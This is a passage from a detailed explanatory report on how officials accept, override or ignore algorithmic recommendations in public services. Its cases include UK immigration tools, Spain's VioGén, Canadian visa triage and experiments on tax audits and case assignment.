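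The form let the caseworker change the result at two points before any recommendation appeared, and one was easier to use than the other. To keep monitoring someone who met none of the listed high-risk criteria, she could select "other" from a menu. To move someone off the tag early because of a vulnerability, she had to record that the evidence was sufficient and justified the change, then confirm that the request came from a manager at Grade 7 or above, a fairly senior rank in the British civil service.

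The form then produced either a red recommendation, to keep the ankle tag, or a green one, to move to the handheld device. The caseworker could accept or reject it. Neither recommendation was to end the monitoring, and the tool had no standard form for that outcome, although under the guidance she was meant to consider it. For a green result, the tool also supplied reasoning written in the first person, such as "I have decided it is proportionate" for the person to change device. A caseworker who wanted to end monitoring had to depart from whichever recommendation the form gave and write her own justification.

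Privacy International adds that she could not revise the harm score, only check whether the minimum period had passed. The training materials are more rigid than the published policy. Hynes and Leslie note that the policy calls the tiers "purely indicative thresholds" and allows the time on each device to vary. A caseworker who knew the policy well might have felt free to depart from the tier, but one who had learned the job from the tool's manual probably would not.

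The approval stage also made it easier to keep someone on the tag than to remove it. By Privacy International's reading of the manual, when a caseworker kept someone on the tag, quality-assurance staff sent her a report with the outcome and any feedback. When she moved someone to a handheld device, an authorising officer had to approve the change and could return the case for amendment. On that reading, the check could catch a tag removed too early but not one kept too long. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a few lines of a redacted document, and it is unclear from the manual what feedback on a maintained tag could lead to. The grade required for sign-off was also higher for ending monitoring. According to Hynes and Leslie, a Higher Executive Officer could sign off an ordinary review, while a proposal to end monitoring went up to a Senior Executive Officer.

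### What 1,768 reviews can and cannot prove

The Home Office completed 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it says it was using the EMRT in all of them. Monitoring continued unchanged in 87 per cent of cases and ended in 0.9 per cent, or about 16. The remaining roughly 12 per cent, a little over 200 people, moved to the handheld device.

Privacy International cites the 0.9 per cent as evidence that human review was defective. The figure shows that officials could end monitoring but rarely did, but it cannot show that the tool was the reason. The law requires the Home Office to monitor people who face deportation unless monitoring would breach their human rights or be impractical, so a low rate would be expected even from careful officials working without software. The extra signature would also have discouraged officials from ending monitoring. Separating these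 causes would require the rate before November 2022, or the rate in similar cases that officials reviewed without the tool, and the complaint includes neither.

The figure is not an override rate either. Any official who ended monitoring after using the EMRT must have departed from its recommendation, because the tool could not recommend ending monitoring. But nobody outside the Home Office knows how many of the other 1,750 or so decisions also departed from the tool's recommendation, by keeping a tag after a green result or removing one after a red. A catch rate cannot be calculated from the totals either, because they don't include the number of cases in which monitoring should have ended.

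Lack of time per file does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the reviews that were done. Hynes and Leslie report that a dedicated team equivalent to 7.57 full-time staff did them, with help from colleagues when needed. If a team of that size had done all 1,768 reviews in 12 weeks, each person would have completed about 19 a week, or one every two hours. The shortage of time showed in missed reviews. From January to late July 2023, the Home Office conducted 3,657 reviews for an average of 3,547 tagged people, about one each, when its policy called for at least two. On 18 July, 622 reviews were overdue. People whose reviews are late stay on the tag, and this default, the strongest in the system, takes effect without a caseworker's agreement.

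It is also unclear when the Home Office stopped using the tool. It has said that it dropped the EMRT in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool made reviews more efficient. Privacy International points to a letter from May 2024 in which the Home Office told a law firm that a support tool had produced a recommendation about its client. The letter seems to conflict with the official account, but the date of the review is blacked out in the published extract, and the review might have taken place before the tool was withdrawn. The bail policy of June 2025 still said that officials "may have access to" such a tool.

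### Overrides that work in one direction only

In Spain's VioGén system, police officers who receive a report of violence by a partner or former partner fill in a questionnaire. The software then assigns the woman one of several risk levels, which determines the protection she gets. By design, officers could raise that level but not lower it, according to the Eticas Foundation's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). They left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

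Such a rule exists because a woman may be killed if the software underestimates the danger, whereas an overestimate takes up police time and places more restrictions on a man who may not need them. Officers can raise the level when they sense a threat that the questionnaire missed, but a tired or sceptical officer cannot lower it. The override can therefore correct only underestimates, and resources that go to overestimated cases are not available for the rest. The 95 per cent is as hard to interpret as the British 0.9 per cent. Officers may have agreed with the software because it was usually right, or because raising a level meant more work and a decision they would have to defend.

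VioGén and the EMRT both made the cautious choice easier. In Spain, caution meant more protection for the person whose case the officer was assessing, but in Britain it meant more surveillance of that person. Nobody told the people assessed in Britain about the harm score, and they had no part in the review unless a lawyer wrote in. A rule that lets officials depart from the software in only one direction is therefore easiest to defend where the agency has said openly which error it fears more. Spain's rule makes this clear, but the British asymmetry came to light through training manuals that campaigners had to request.

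### Triage or decision

The Home Office disputes this description of IPIC. It says the tool sorts work and has no part in deciding whether to grant an application, order a removal or set bail conditions. The programme behind IPIC aims to digitise workflow and save staff time, according to the ICO's November 2024 decision notice on a freedom-of-information dispute. A person reviews each recommendation, and the Home Office says it encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. It collects reasons for rejections but not for acceptances because rejections help it find faults in the rules or the data. It also tests a sample of the data every year.

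Requiring a reason only for rejections makes sense, because maintainers learn from a rejection that a caseworker disagrees with a rule, while reasons for acceptances would mostly be boilerplate. But this argument does not explain the different time limits, and it holds only if staff choose a more informative reason than "not listed".

Privacy International concedes that IPIC does not, strictly speaking, make any of the decisions on the Home Office's list, but argues that its recommendations propose specific acts of enforcement. In its response to an inspection, the Home Office included "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they come to report, among the steps that IPIC covers. An official who accepts such a proposal does more than change a case's priority. Privacy International also sees a contradiction in the Home Office's refusal to publish more. Officials argued that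 migrants could make spurious claims to get a low-priority recommendation, and the group answers that nobody can game a tool that has no influence on outcomes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who fears removal benefits from a low place in the queue even if the tool only sorts cases, though that benefit suggests that sorting itself has consequences.

Little is known publicly about how caseworkers use the reject button. The law firm Duncan Lewis searched the files that the Home Office had released to its clients and found some rejected recommendations. Privacy International's summary describes these as clear-cut cases, such as a person who still needed an emergency travel document. The group infers that reviews are superficial. A handful of files from one firm's clients is too few to establish this, but they fit a pattern in which staff reject a recommendation when a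 database field contradicts it and seldom because of a judgement about the whole case.

In the 2024 notice, the ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and involved no profiling, although the Home Office's own data protection assessment says that it does. The notice concerned which documents the Home Office could withhold. It did not settle whether the human review is real enough to satisfy data protection law, which is the issue in the complaint of 18 August 2025 about IPIC and the EMRT. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the Commissioner was looking into the claims and that Privacy International wanted an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated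 recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still listed no outcome. The reprimand that the ICO issued to the Home Office that November was about Helios and did not decide the complaint.

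## Who decides which cases an official sees, and who picks them better?

An official can reject only the recommendations she sees. The filters behind IPIC's "get next" queue, for example, can keep a case from reaching her. Agencies can choose cases in several other ways, and each tends to miss different mistakes.

### Five ways to choose the files

The table applies five methods to the invented benefits office, which receives 1,000 applications a month and has time to read 200 in full.

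| Method | In the benefits office | Who chooses | Mistakes that officials tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | The next file opens when the official closes the last one | Whoever sets the filters and the order | Any in files that the filters exclude |
| Ranked list | Officials see all 1,000 files in order of risk score and start at the top | The software, unless officials skip down the list | Those with low scores |
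| Flag above a threshold | The software marks every file that scores above 70 | Whoever sets the threshold | Those that score 70 or less |
| Officials' own picks | Each official chooses some of the files she reads | The official | Those that nobody suspects |
| Random sample | A lottery picks files from the whole month | Nobody | Most of them, but no particular kind |

A ranked list gives officials more freedom than a "get next" button because they can see what is further down. A threshold works much like a ranking until the workload changes. If officials can read 200 applications a month and 350 are flagged for scoring above 70, they need another way to choose which to read. If only 90 are flagged, they have time to spare and no guidance on how to use it. They may also assume that unflagged applications are correct, although a score of 69 means almost the same as a score of 71.

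Random sampling is an inefficient way to find mistakes. The office makes 60 wrong recommendations a month, so 200 random files would contain about 12 of them, compared with 36 in the top 200 of the ranking. But a random sample can show what the ranking misses. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one benefits system describes how agents manually spot-check a random selection of claims for which the system predicts no change in benefits, so even these claims have some chance of reaching a person.

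Suppose officials notice three-quarters of the 36 mistakes in the top 200 files. With perfect attention, they would notice the other nine. No improvement to the override button would help with the 24 mistakes in files that officials confirm from a summary. The office's records will still show that an official decided those cases.

Officials might find more of these mistakes if they could choose some files themselves. An official who knows that employers report late could search for applicants whose job ended in the past month. Suppose 40 of the 800 unread files fit this description and contain ten of the 24 remaining mistakes. A quarter of her picks would then contain a mistake, compared with 18 per cent of the files at the top of the ranking. But if the 40 files contain only one mistake, she would do about as well picking files at random. Full access lets her test her hunch if she also has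 the time.

### Mistakes that leave no evidence

The office may never learn that its ranking is flawed. It finds out whether a recommendation was right only when an official reads the file, and the ranking determines which files officials read. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the established outcome of a case, here "mistake" or "no mistake", and the office has labels only for the cases that the ranking selected.

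Suppose officials read the top 200 files and find all 36 mistakes in them. The records will then contain 36 mistakes, all in high-scoring files. A manager who counts the 800 unread files as free of mistakes will conclude that the ranking caught every mistake, when it caught 60 per cent. If the supplier makes the same assumption when retraining the software, the software will learn that applications like the cleaner's are safe and may rank the next one even lower. Leaving out the unread files avoids this error, but the software then learns only from the kinds of application that already scored high.

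Objections fill part of the gap, but people who receive money by mistake rarely object, and neither do people who don't know that they can. The labels from objections are therefore selective too.

The same problem makes it hard to judge from past records whether officials or software choose cases better. A tax authority knows how much a firm evaded only if it audited the firm. If a new algorithm would have picked firms that inspectors passed over, the authority has to audit those firms to find out how much they evaded.

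### What Canadian visa officers see

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022, it extended this to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The software can approve one part of an application, but it never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

*Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (Bellissimo, 2022), a law firm's brief to a parliamentary committee, describes how visa applications are sorted. Rules written by experienced officers first pick out complex applications and send them straight to an officer. A statistical model then uses patterns in past decisions to sort the rest into low, medium and high complexity. The next step depends on eligibility, which is whether the person meets the visa requirements, and admissibility, which includes security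 and criminal checks.

| Application | Who decides eligibility | Who decides admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Complex under the officers' rules | An officer | An officer |
| Medium or high complexity | An officer | An officer |
| Low complexity | The software, though an officer can overturn its approval | An officer |
| Low complexity, redirected as a check | An officer | An officer |

The check in the last row comes from IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The department redirects "a certain percentage" of the applications chosen for automatic approval to full human review, to test whether the system is fair and works as intended. The briefing doesn't give the percentage or explain how the department picks these applications. A person makes the final decision on every visitor visa. However, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology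 across the department*, software gives final approval to some applications for an electronic travel authorisation, which visa-exempt visitors need before flying to Canada.

Redirecting some files to officers gives the department labels it would otherwise lack, but only for applications the software would have approved. These labels record an officer's opinion, not whether the visitor obeyed the conditions of the visa. Bellissimo notes that the department also feeds data on visitors who broke their conditions back into the model. However, it can collect such data only about people it let in. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have gone home on time, so the department can detect excessive leniency from the data much more easily than excessive strictness.

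Officers are not supposed to see how the software reached its result. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) analysed the department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian agencies must complete for such systems. According to the assessment, officers do not know the rules behind the sorting or the automatic approvals and receive no information about the system's analysis. Most of the questions are closed, and only nine of the 65 about risk ask for a longer explanation. Das and colleagues found little detail about how the complexity tiers work or how the routing affects outcomes.

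The way officers' work is organised must still reveal part of the result to them. An officer who receives a low-complexity file for an admissibility check can tell that the software approved eligibility, since she can overturn that approval. For other files, the evidence is less direct. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department's triage tools sort applications into "bins" and generate notes from information in the case system, and that the department then assigns the files to officers with suitable skills. An officer who gets all her files from a bin of difficult applications could probably guess how the software classified them.

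Practice has also varied between programmes. According to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a 2021 pilot for spousal applications produced reports for officers to use in their eligibility decisions, and the department deleted them after use. For visitor visas, the lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that she had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. This is consistent with the design in the impact assessment, though notes show only what officers chose to write down. The few mentions she saw may not have come from the triage software, because officers can also create "risk indicators" themselves in Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool.

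Hiding the classification has a clear advantage, because an officer who sees that a file is "high complexity" may start looking for reasons to refuse it. But if she doesn't know why the software approved an applicant's eligibility, she has little reason to question the approval. The impact assessment allows her to revisit eligibility if she comes across relevant information, but in a check of security and criminal records, she may never look at the bank statements or employment letters that would provide it.

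She may also have very little time. Ziaie Moayyed cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. IRCC reports that its system makes eligibility assessments of simple files 87 per cent faster, which should leave more time for difficult ones, but that figure does not measure whether the software picks the right files for full review. Applicants cannot easily test that either. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge the classification.

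### Colombia's rights petitions

All Canadian visitor visa applications reach an officer at some stage, but Colombia's Constitutional Court fully reviews only the cases it selects. In Colombia, people can ask a judge for a *tutela*, an order to protect a fundamental right. The Constitutional Court's guide, *ABECÉ de la Acción de Tutela*, explains that courts across the country send their tutela files to the Constitutional Court, which numbers each file. A selection chamber then sets the range of files it will study that month. The court develops its case law from the rulings it selects, so its choice of cases also affects people who never went to court.

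Software called PretorIA is meant to make that selection more efficient. *IA e inclusión*, a study by the Latin American digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, traces the software to Prometea, an Argentine system that the court tried out and presented publicly in early 2019. According to the study, PretorIA's task is to classify or label the rulings that judges send in.

Unlike ranking, labelling petitions by subject need not put one ahead of another. Staff searching for rulings on pensions could find all those with that label and choose among them. The risk is that a label is wrong or missing. A petition about an unfamiliar kind of harm is probably harder to label than an ordinary pension claim, but a court that sets precedents may especially want to find it.

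The court still receives and numbers every file, so staff could in principle open a petition with a missing label by its number or when someone draws attention to it. But it is unclear whether they can search all the petitions without the labels, or how often they open one that the labels did not bring up. If they rarely open such petitions, having access to every file will make little difference to which cases the court selects.

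### When a summary is quicker to read

Even an official who opens the right case may not read the original documents. Canadian visa officers can see details from several applications at once in Chinook, which IRCC describes as an Excel-based tool built without artificial intelligence. Chinook also generates standard notes for refusals. According to an official affidavit that Meurrens Law summarises, officers who open the tool see a reminder that it does not replace a review of the documents. This suggests that the department saw a risk that officers would rely on the spreadsheet.

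The British Home Office tested something similar with asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise a transcript. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots in 2024. In one pilot 60 decision-makers had the tool, and in the other 45 did. Each pilot also had a comparison group of 15. Across both pilots, participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

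Decision-makers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. They evidently still read the transcripts, but faster or less fully, and the evaluation could not show which passages got less attention. Participants logged the times themselves.

Nobody found that the summaries made decisions worse. In a sample of cases, similar proportions of decisions in both groups passed the department's quality check. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, although people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The pilot was also easier than ordinary use, because specialists first checked every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. It therefore could not show whether decision-makers would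 have caught those errors themselves.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some interviewees said that this reduced the time they saved. If finding the passage behind one statement takes five minutes, five checks would take 25 minutes, more than the 23 minutes saved. With page references, all five might take two minutes. Only 42 per cent of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. A further 23 per cent, only about six of the 26 respondents, were not fully confident in it.

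A second tool in the same trial, Asylum Policy Search, did provide references. It answered questions about conditions in applicants' home countries, and its designers intended users to open the full policy documents as well. Decision-makers who used it reported saving 37 minutes per case, so references do not necessarily cancel out the time saved. But the tasks were different, and there may be more time to save when searching many documents than when reading one transcript.

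The summary tool became operational in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. A caseworker who reads the summary first may also notice less of what it left out.

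Later checks suggest that errors were more common than in the pilot. In October 2026 the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries, or 22 per cent, failed. The specialists may have applied a different standard from the pilot's, and 22 per cent is a fair estimate for all summaries only if the sample was representative.

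The rules therefore still give decision-makers access to the original transcript, but checking the summary against it takes up much of the time saved. In the unchecked cases, the Home Office will probably learn of an error only if a caseworker notices and reports it. A low number of reports could mean that the summaries are good or that few people compare them with the transcripts.

### Tax audits in Senegal

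An experiment can avoid the selective labels problem by having officials and software each choose some cases, then having staff examine both sets. In Senegal, tax inspectors selected half of the firms in the annual audit programme, and an algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm was a risk score with rules that people could inspect. It used data that the researchers had only recently been able to digitise.

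*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reported that audits selected by the algorithm detected 89 per cent less evasion than those selected by inspectors, and were 18 percentage points less likely to take place. The later summary published with *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures as 47 per cent and 17 points.

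The two summaries are otherwise almost identical, and neither explains the change. Since the share of audits that took place hardly changed, the revision probably concerns how the researchers measured or analysed the detected evasion, but this is a guess. The later figure is better to use. A World Bank team verified in 2026 that the published code reproduces the paper's results. The effect has the same direction in both versions, but such a large revision is a reason for caution about its exact size.

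Even the lower figure may reflect more than how well each side chose. Staff carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits, and they may have put less effort into the ones they did. If the 47 per cent covers all selected firms, some of the gap comes from audits that never happened. For example, if staff audited 80 per cent of the inspectors' selections and 63 per cent of the algorithm's, and the average audit found the same amount in both groups, audits of the algorithm's half would detect about 21 per cent less evasion even though its choices were just as good. If the figure covers only completed audits, missing audits cannot explain any of the gap, but differences in effort still could.

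In this experiment, the algorithm did not reduce corruption, and its audits were less cost-effective than those the inspectors chose. The usual argument for taking such choices away from inspectors is that they may protect friends or demand bribes. Brockmeyer and colleagues also estimated that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

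### Assigning cases in Peru

Officials may also know which colleague should handle a case. This knowledge mattered when Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested automated assignment in the unit that penalises firms for breaking environmental rules. An analyst drafts the charges, then a report on the firm's response, and finally a decision. A case expires if it isn't decided within nine months of the notice of charges, or 12 with an extension. Team leaders had traditionally assigned cases as they saw fit, often unevenly.

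In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and was hiring dozens of temporary analysts. It developed an algorithm to fill each analyst's list by solving a knapsack problem, which here meant choosing the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the analyst's working time. The algorithm used each case's complexity, its legal deadline and the number of days each document would probably take.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared case assignment by an algorithm and by managers in a randomised experiment. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The organisers then erased the control group's lists and asked managers to distribute those cases among the same analysts. This gave both methods a similar mix of cases. The final sample had 39 analysts with 572 cases from managers and 56 analysts with 833 cases from the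 algorithm.

By the end of December, analysts had finished 44.1 per cent of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8 per cent of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for economic sector and for differences among cases and among analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level and only with the full set of adjustments. Adjusting for sector alone gives a reduction of 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, so the true effect could easily be zero. The study found no clear difference in fines or appeals, but these could be observed only for cases that had progressed far enough.

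Managers probably did better because they gave difficult cases to people who could handle them. In the managers' group, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. In the algorithm's group, the difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Most of the loss in timely completion under automated assignment came from complex cases. The reduction was about 9 points larger for these than for simple cases, where it was close to zero.

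It is less clear that managers' personal knowledge of their staff was essential. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the algorithm could not take their experience into account. Personnel records later contained that information. An algorithm that used it might have recovered some of the loss, although it would still have lacked what managers knew about people's writing or reliability under pressure. Managers may also have done better than usual because they had fewer analysts to consider.

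The same experiment tested a milder way of influencing the order of work. The lists showed suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, and analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish these on time. This result too was significant only at the 10 per cent level with the full adjustments. The effect appeared mainly where managers had assigned the cases. Part of it may have come from analysts doing dated cases before undated ones, which would mean that even optional dates can influence which case an official opens next.

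### What might explain who picks better

The evidence from Senegal and Peru favours officials, but two agencies are a narrow basis for a general rule, and Ferreira worked on both studies. He and Cermeño León also cite research by Duflo and colleagues, who compared random environmental inspections in India with ones that regulators targeted themselves. They read it as another case where weakening officials' judgement can reduce performance.

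Data quality probably explains part of the pattern. A risk score for tax audits can use a firm's declarations and trade records, but not an inspector's observation that a shop with almost no reported sales is always full. Such knowledge should give less of an advantage as records become more complete and up to date, and it may also matter less in routine cases, where there is little to know beyond what is on the form. IRCC's software mainly handles routine cases and leaves the difficult ones to officers, but the department's published figure on speed cannot show whether officers would have chosen different files for full review.

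An official with excellent information can still use it for her own ends. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of cash transfers and anti-corruption monitoring in which limits on discretion could help by reducing favouritism or leakage, or by strengthening weak incentives. They also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that workers regarded algorithmic assignment as fairer than human assignment and became more productive. The Peruvian experiment showed no sign of this benefit, since the algorithm did no better in teams where managers distributed work more unevenly.

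Who picks cases better also depends on what the agency wants. The Senegalese study measured detected evasion, and the Peruvian study measured cases finished on time. Inspectors could detect more evasion while repeatedly auditing firms they know and leaving others alone. An agency that wants every firm to face a similar chance of audit might accept detecting less evasion.

Both experiments compared officials' choices with an algorithm's list that officials could not formally change. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that results may differ when managers can override the algorithm's recommendations. A tax inspector with that power could remove a firm she knows has closed and replace it with one she has good reason to suspect. She could also remove a firm that belongs to a friend, and the agency would need to look at her reasons to tell the difference.

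## How often do officials depart from recommendations, and why?

An agency can easily count how often officials override its software, but the count is hard to interpret. An official who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion on her own, given up a different view, or never looked at the recommendation.

In the invented benefits office, officials override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. That rate does not show how many decisions changed because of the software. The software changed none if officials would have made the other 950 decisions the same way without it, but it changed 100 if they disagreed with 100 of those recommendations and followed them anyway.

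An official who ignores the software can still seem to follow it most of the time. Suppose it recommends granting 90 per cent of claims, and she also grants 90 per cent, for unrelated reasons. Her decisions will match the recommendations in 82 per cent of claims (81 per cent granted and 1 per cent refused). The records will show an override rate of 18 per cent, as if she had considered every recommendation and rejected nearly a fifth of them.

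### A recommendation that judges did not read

Pennsylvania courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It adds up points for age, previous convictions and other factors to estimate whether a person will be convicted again within three years of release. The state's sentencing commission had planned to show judges the score, but dropped the idea after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. Judges now see only a small text box on the sentencing form. For people with a low or high score, it reads "Additional Information", which usually means the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report. For everyone else, it reads "NA".

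For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case where it had affected their decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

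The judges already had settled habits. Some ordered reports in all trial cases, some only in serious ones, and some almost never. For recommendations to order a report, a judge who always orders one would have an override rate of 0 per cent and a judge who never does would have a rate of 100 per cent, even if neither had read the recommendations.

Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. Those who did were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so other judges may use the tool even less. Pruss has also campaigned against such technology, but the sentencing commission's analysis supports her main finding. The commission found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

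### Why one per cent in Poland does not mean that clerks agreed

Poland had one of the lowest reported override rates. From 2014, job centres in almost 350 towns and cities used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on 24 items of data. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30 per cent of people received the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and job centres offered them little in practice. Clerks could reject the computed profile, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions.

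The table compares this with two rates from systems described earlier.

| Service | What officials did | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Changed the computed profile | Just under 1 per cent | Cases in early statistics, total not given |
| Spanish police using VioGén | Raised the risk level | 5 per cent | Assessed cases, in which officers could not lower the level |
| Kentucky judges | Required money despite a recommendation of lenient bail | About half | Low- and moderate-risk cases after the 2011 law |

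The rules on overrides differed so much that these rates can't be used to rank the three groups by independence. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation with a few words by telephone. In Poland, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

Accuracy is also unlikely to explain why Polish clerks accepted 99 per cent of the profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, argue that the algorithm did not meet basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. These flaws do not establish how many profiles were wrong, but careful clerks would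 probably have disagreed with the software more often.

The statistics may leave out some disagreement. Clerks asked each person questions, such as what mainly prevented a return to work, then matched the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different option before the software ran. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks may sometimes have fitted the result to what the person hoped for, but it does not explain how. If clerks did this through the questionnaire, the records would show that they accepted the recommendation.

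### What child-protection teams said about the scores

One way to tell agreement from deference is to have officials form a view before they see the output. Douglas County in Colorado did this when it introduced a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. At the time of the study, the chance of removal was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. The score comes without a recommended action, so there is no override rate to measure.

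Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk scores. Each team read and discussed the family's history and the new report, then decided whether to suggest an investigation. Teams with access then opened the score and were supposed to consider it in their final decision. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

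The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but scores in between gave them little help with a yes-or-no decision. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, so a team could have chosen a level of risk above which it would normally investigate. The teams in the transcripts discussed only the score, and none chose such a level.

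Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned such a score. When a score did not match, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They argued that the tool lacked context and gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular risk factors, such as alcohol.

Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so it could not account for a new injury or a recent divorce. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only history was a single drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records.

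Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and took the uncertainty about the child's injuries more seriously. In the other, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. We cannot express these two changes as a share of the 207 reports, because only some of the reports went to teams that could see a score.

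Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no significant association. The estimate is imprecise, so the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could have been roughly three times those at a score of 1, or well below them. The lack of a clear link is still surprising, because if scores and decisions both track the same danger, teams should investigate high-scoring reports more often even when nobody reads the scores. The likely reason is that the teams judged whether each report needed an investigation, while the software predicted a removal over two years without using the report.

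The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. The county has since changed its meetings and the tool, so its teams may now respond differently.

### Blending, ignoring and deferring

People who use such tools often describe a larger influence than the transcripts show. Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States for *From satisficing to artificing*. Nine described blending the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described ignoring it, and one deferred to it. The counts total more than 13 because some people fitted more than one group.

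Snow counted people as blending if they were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, which is a weaker test than whether they changed the decision. One interviewee said that a score of 20 on a case she had decided not to pursue would make her look again, though it might not change her mind. A team in Douglas County could have reconsidered cases in the same way, and its decisions would not show it. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool, so they could only describe what they expected to do.

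The only example of deference came from a hypothetical case in which the software had raised five warning flags about a child, but the practitioner's own meetings with the child had given no cause for concern. She said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that she was being cautious about the child's safety more than trusting the software, and found nobody who would drop a worrying case because of a low score. Both changed decisions in Douglas County were also changed in favour of more action. Child protection officials may accept warnings more readily than reassurances.

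### Do officials trust software more than people?

Warnings about automation bias often assume that people give a number special weight because it comes from a computer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three Dutch experiments. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

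The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants could not follow both the score and the evaluation. The table shows how many chose to let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the score when an algorithm produced it | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
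| Followed the score when consultants produced it | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed it when the teacher had a Moroccan surname* | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Followed it when the teacher had a Dutch surname* | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |

*Participants of Dutch descent only: 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

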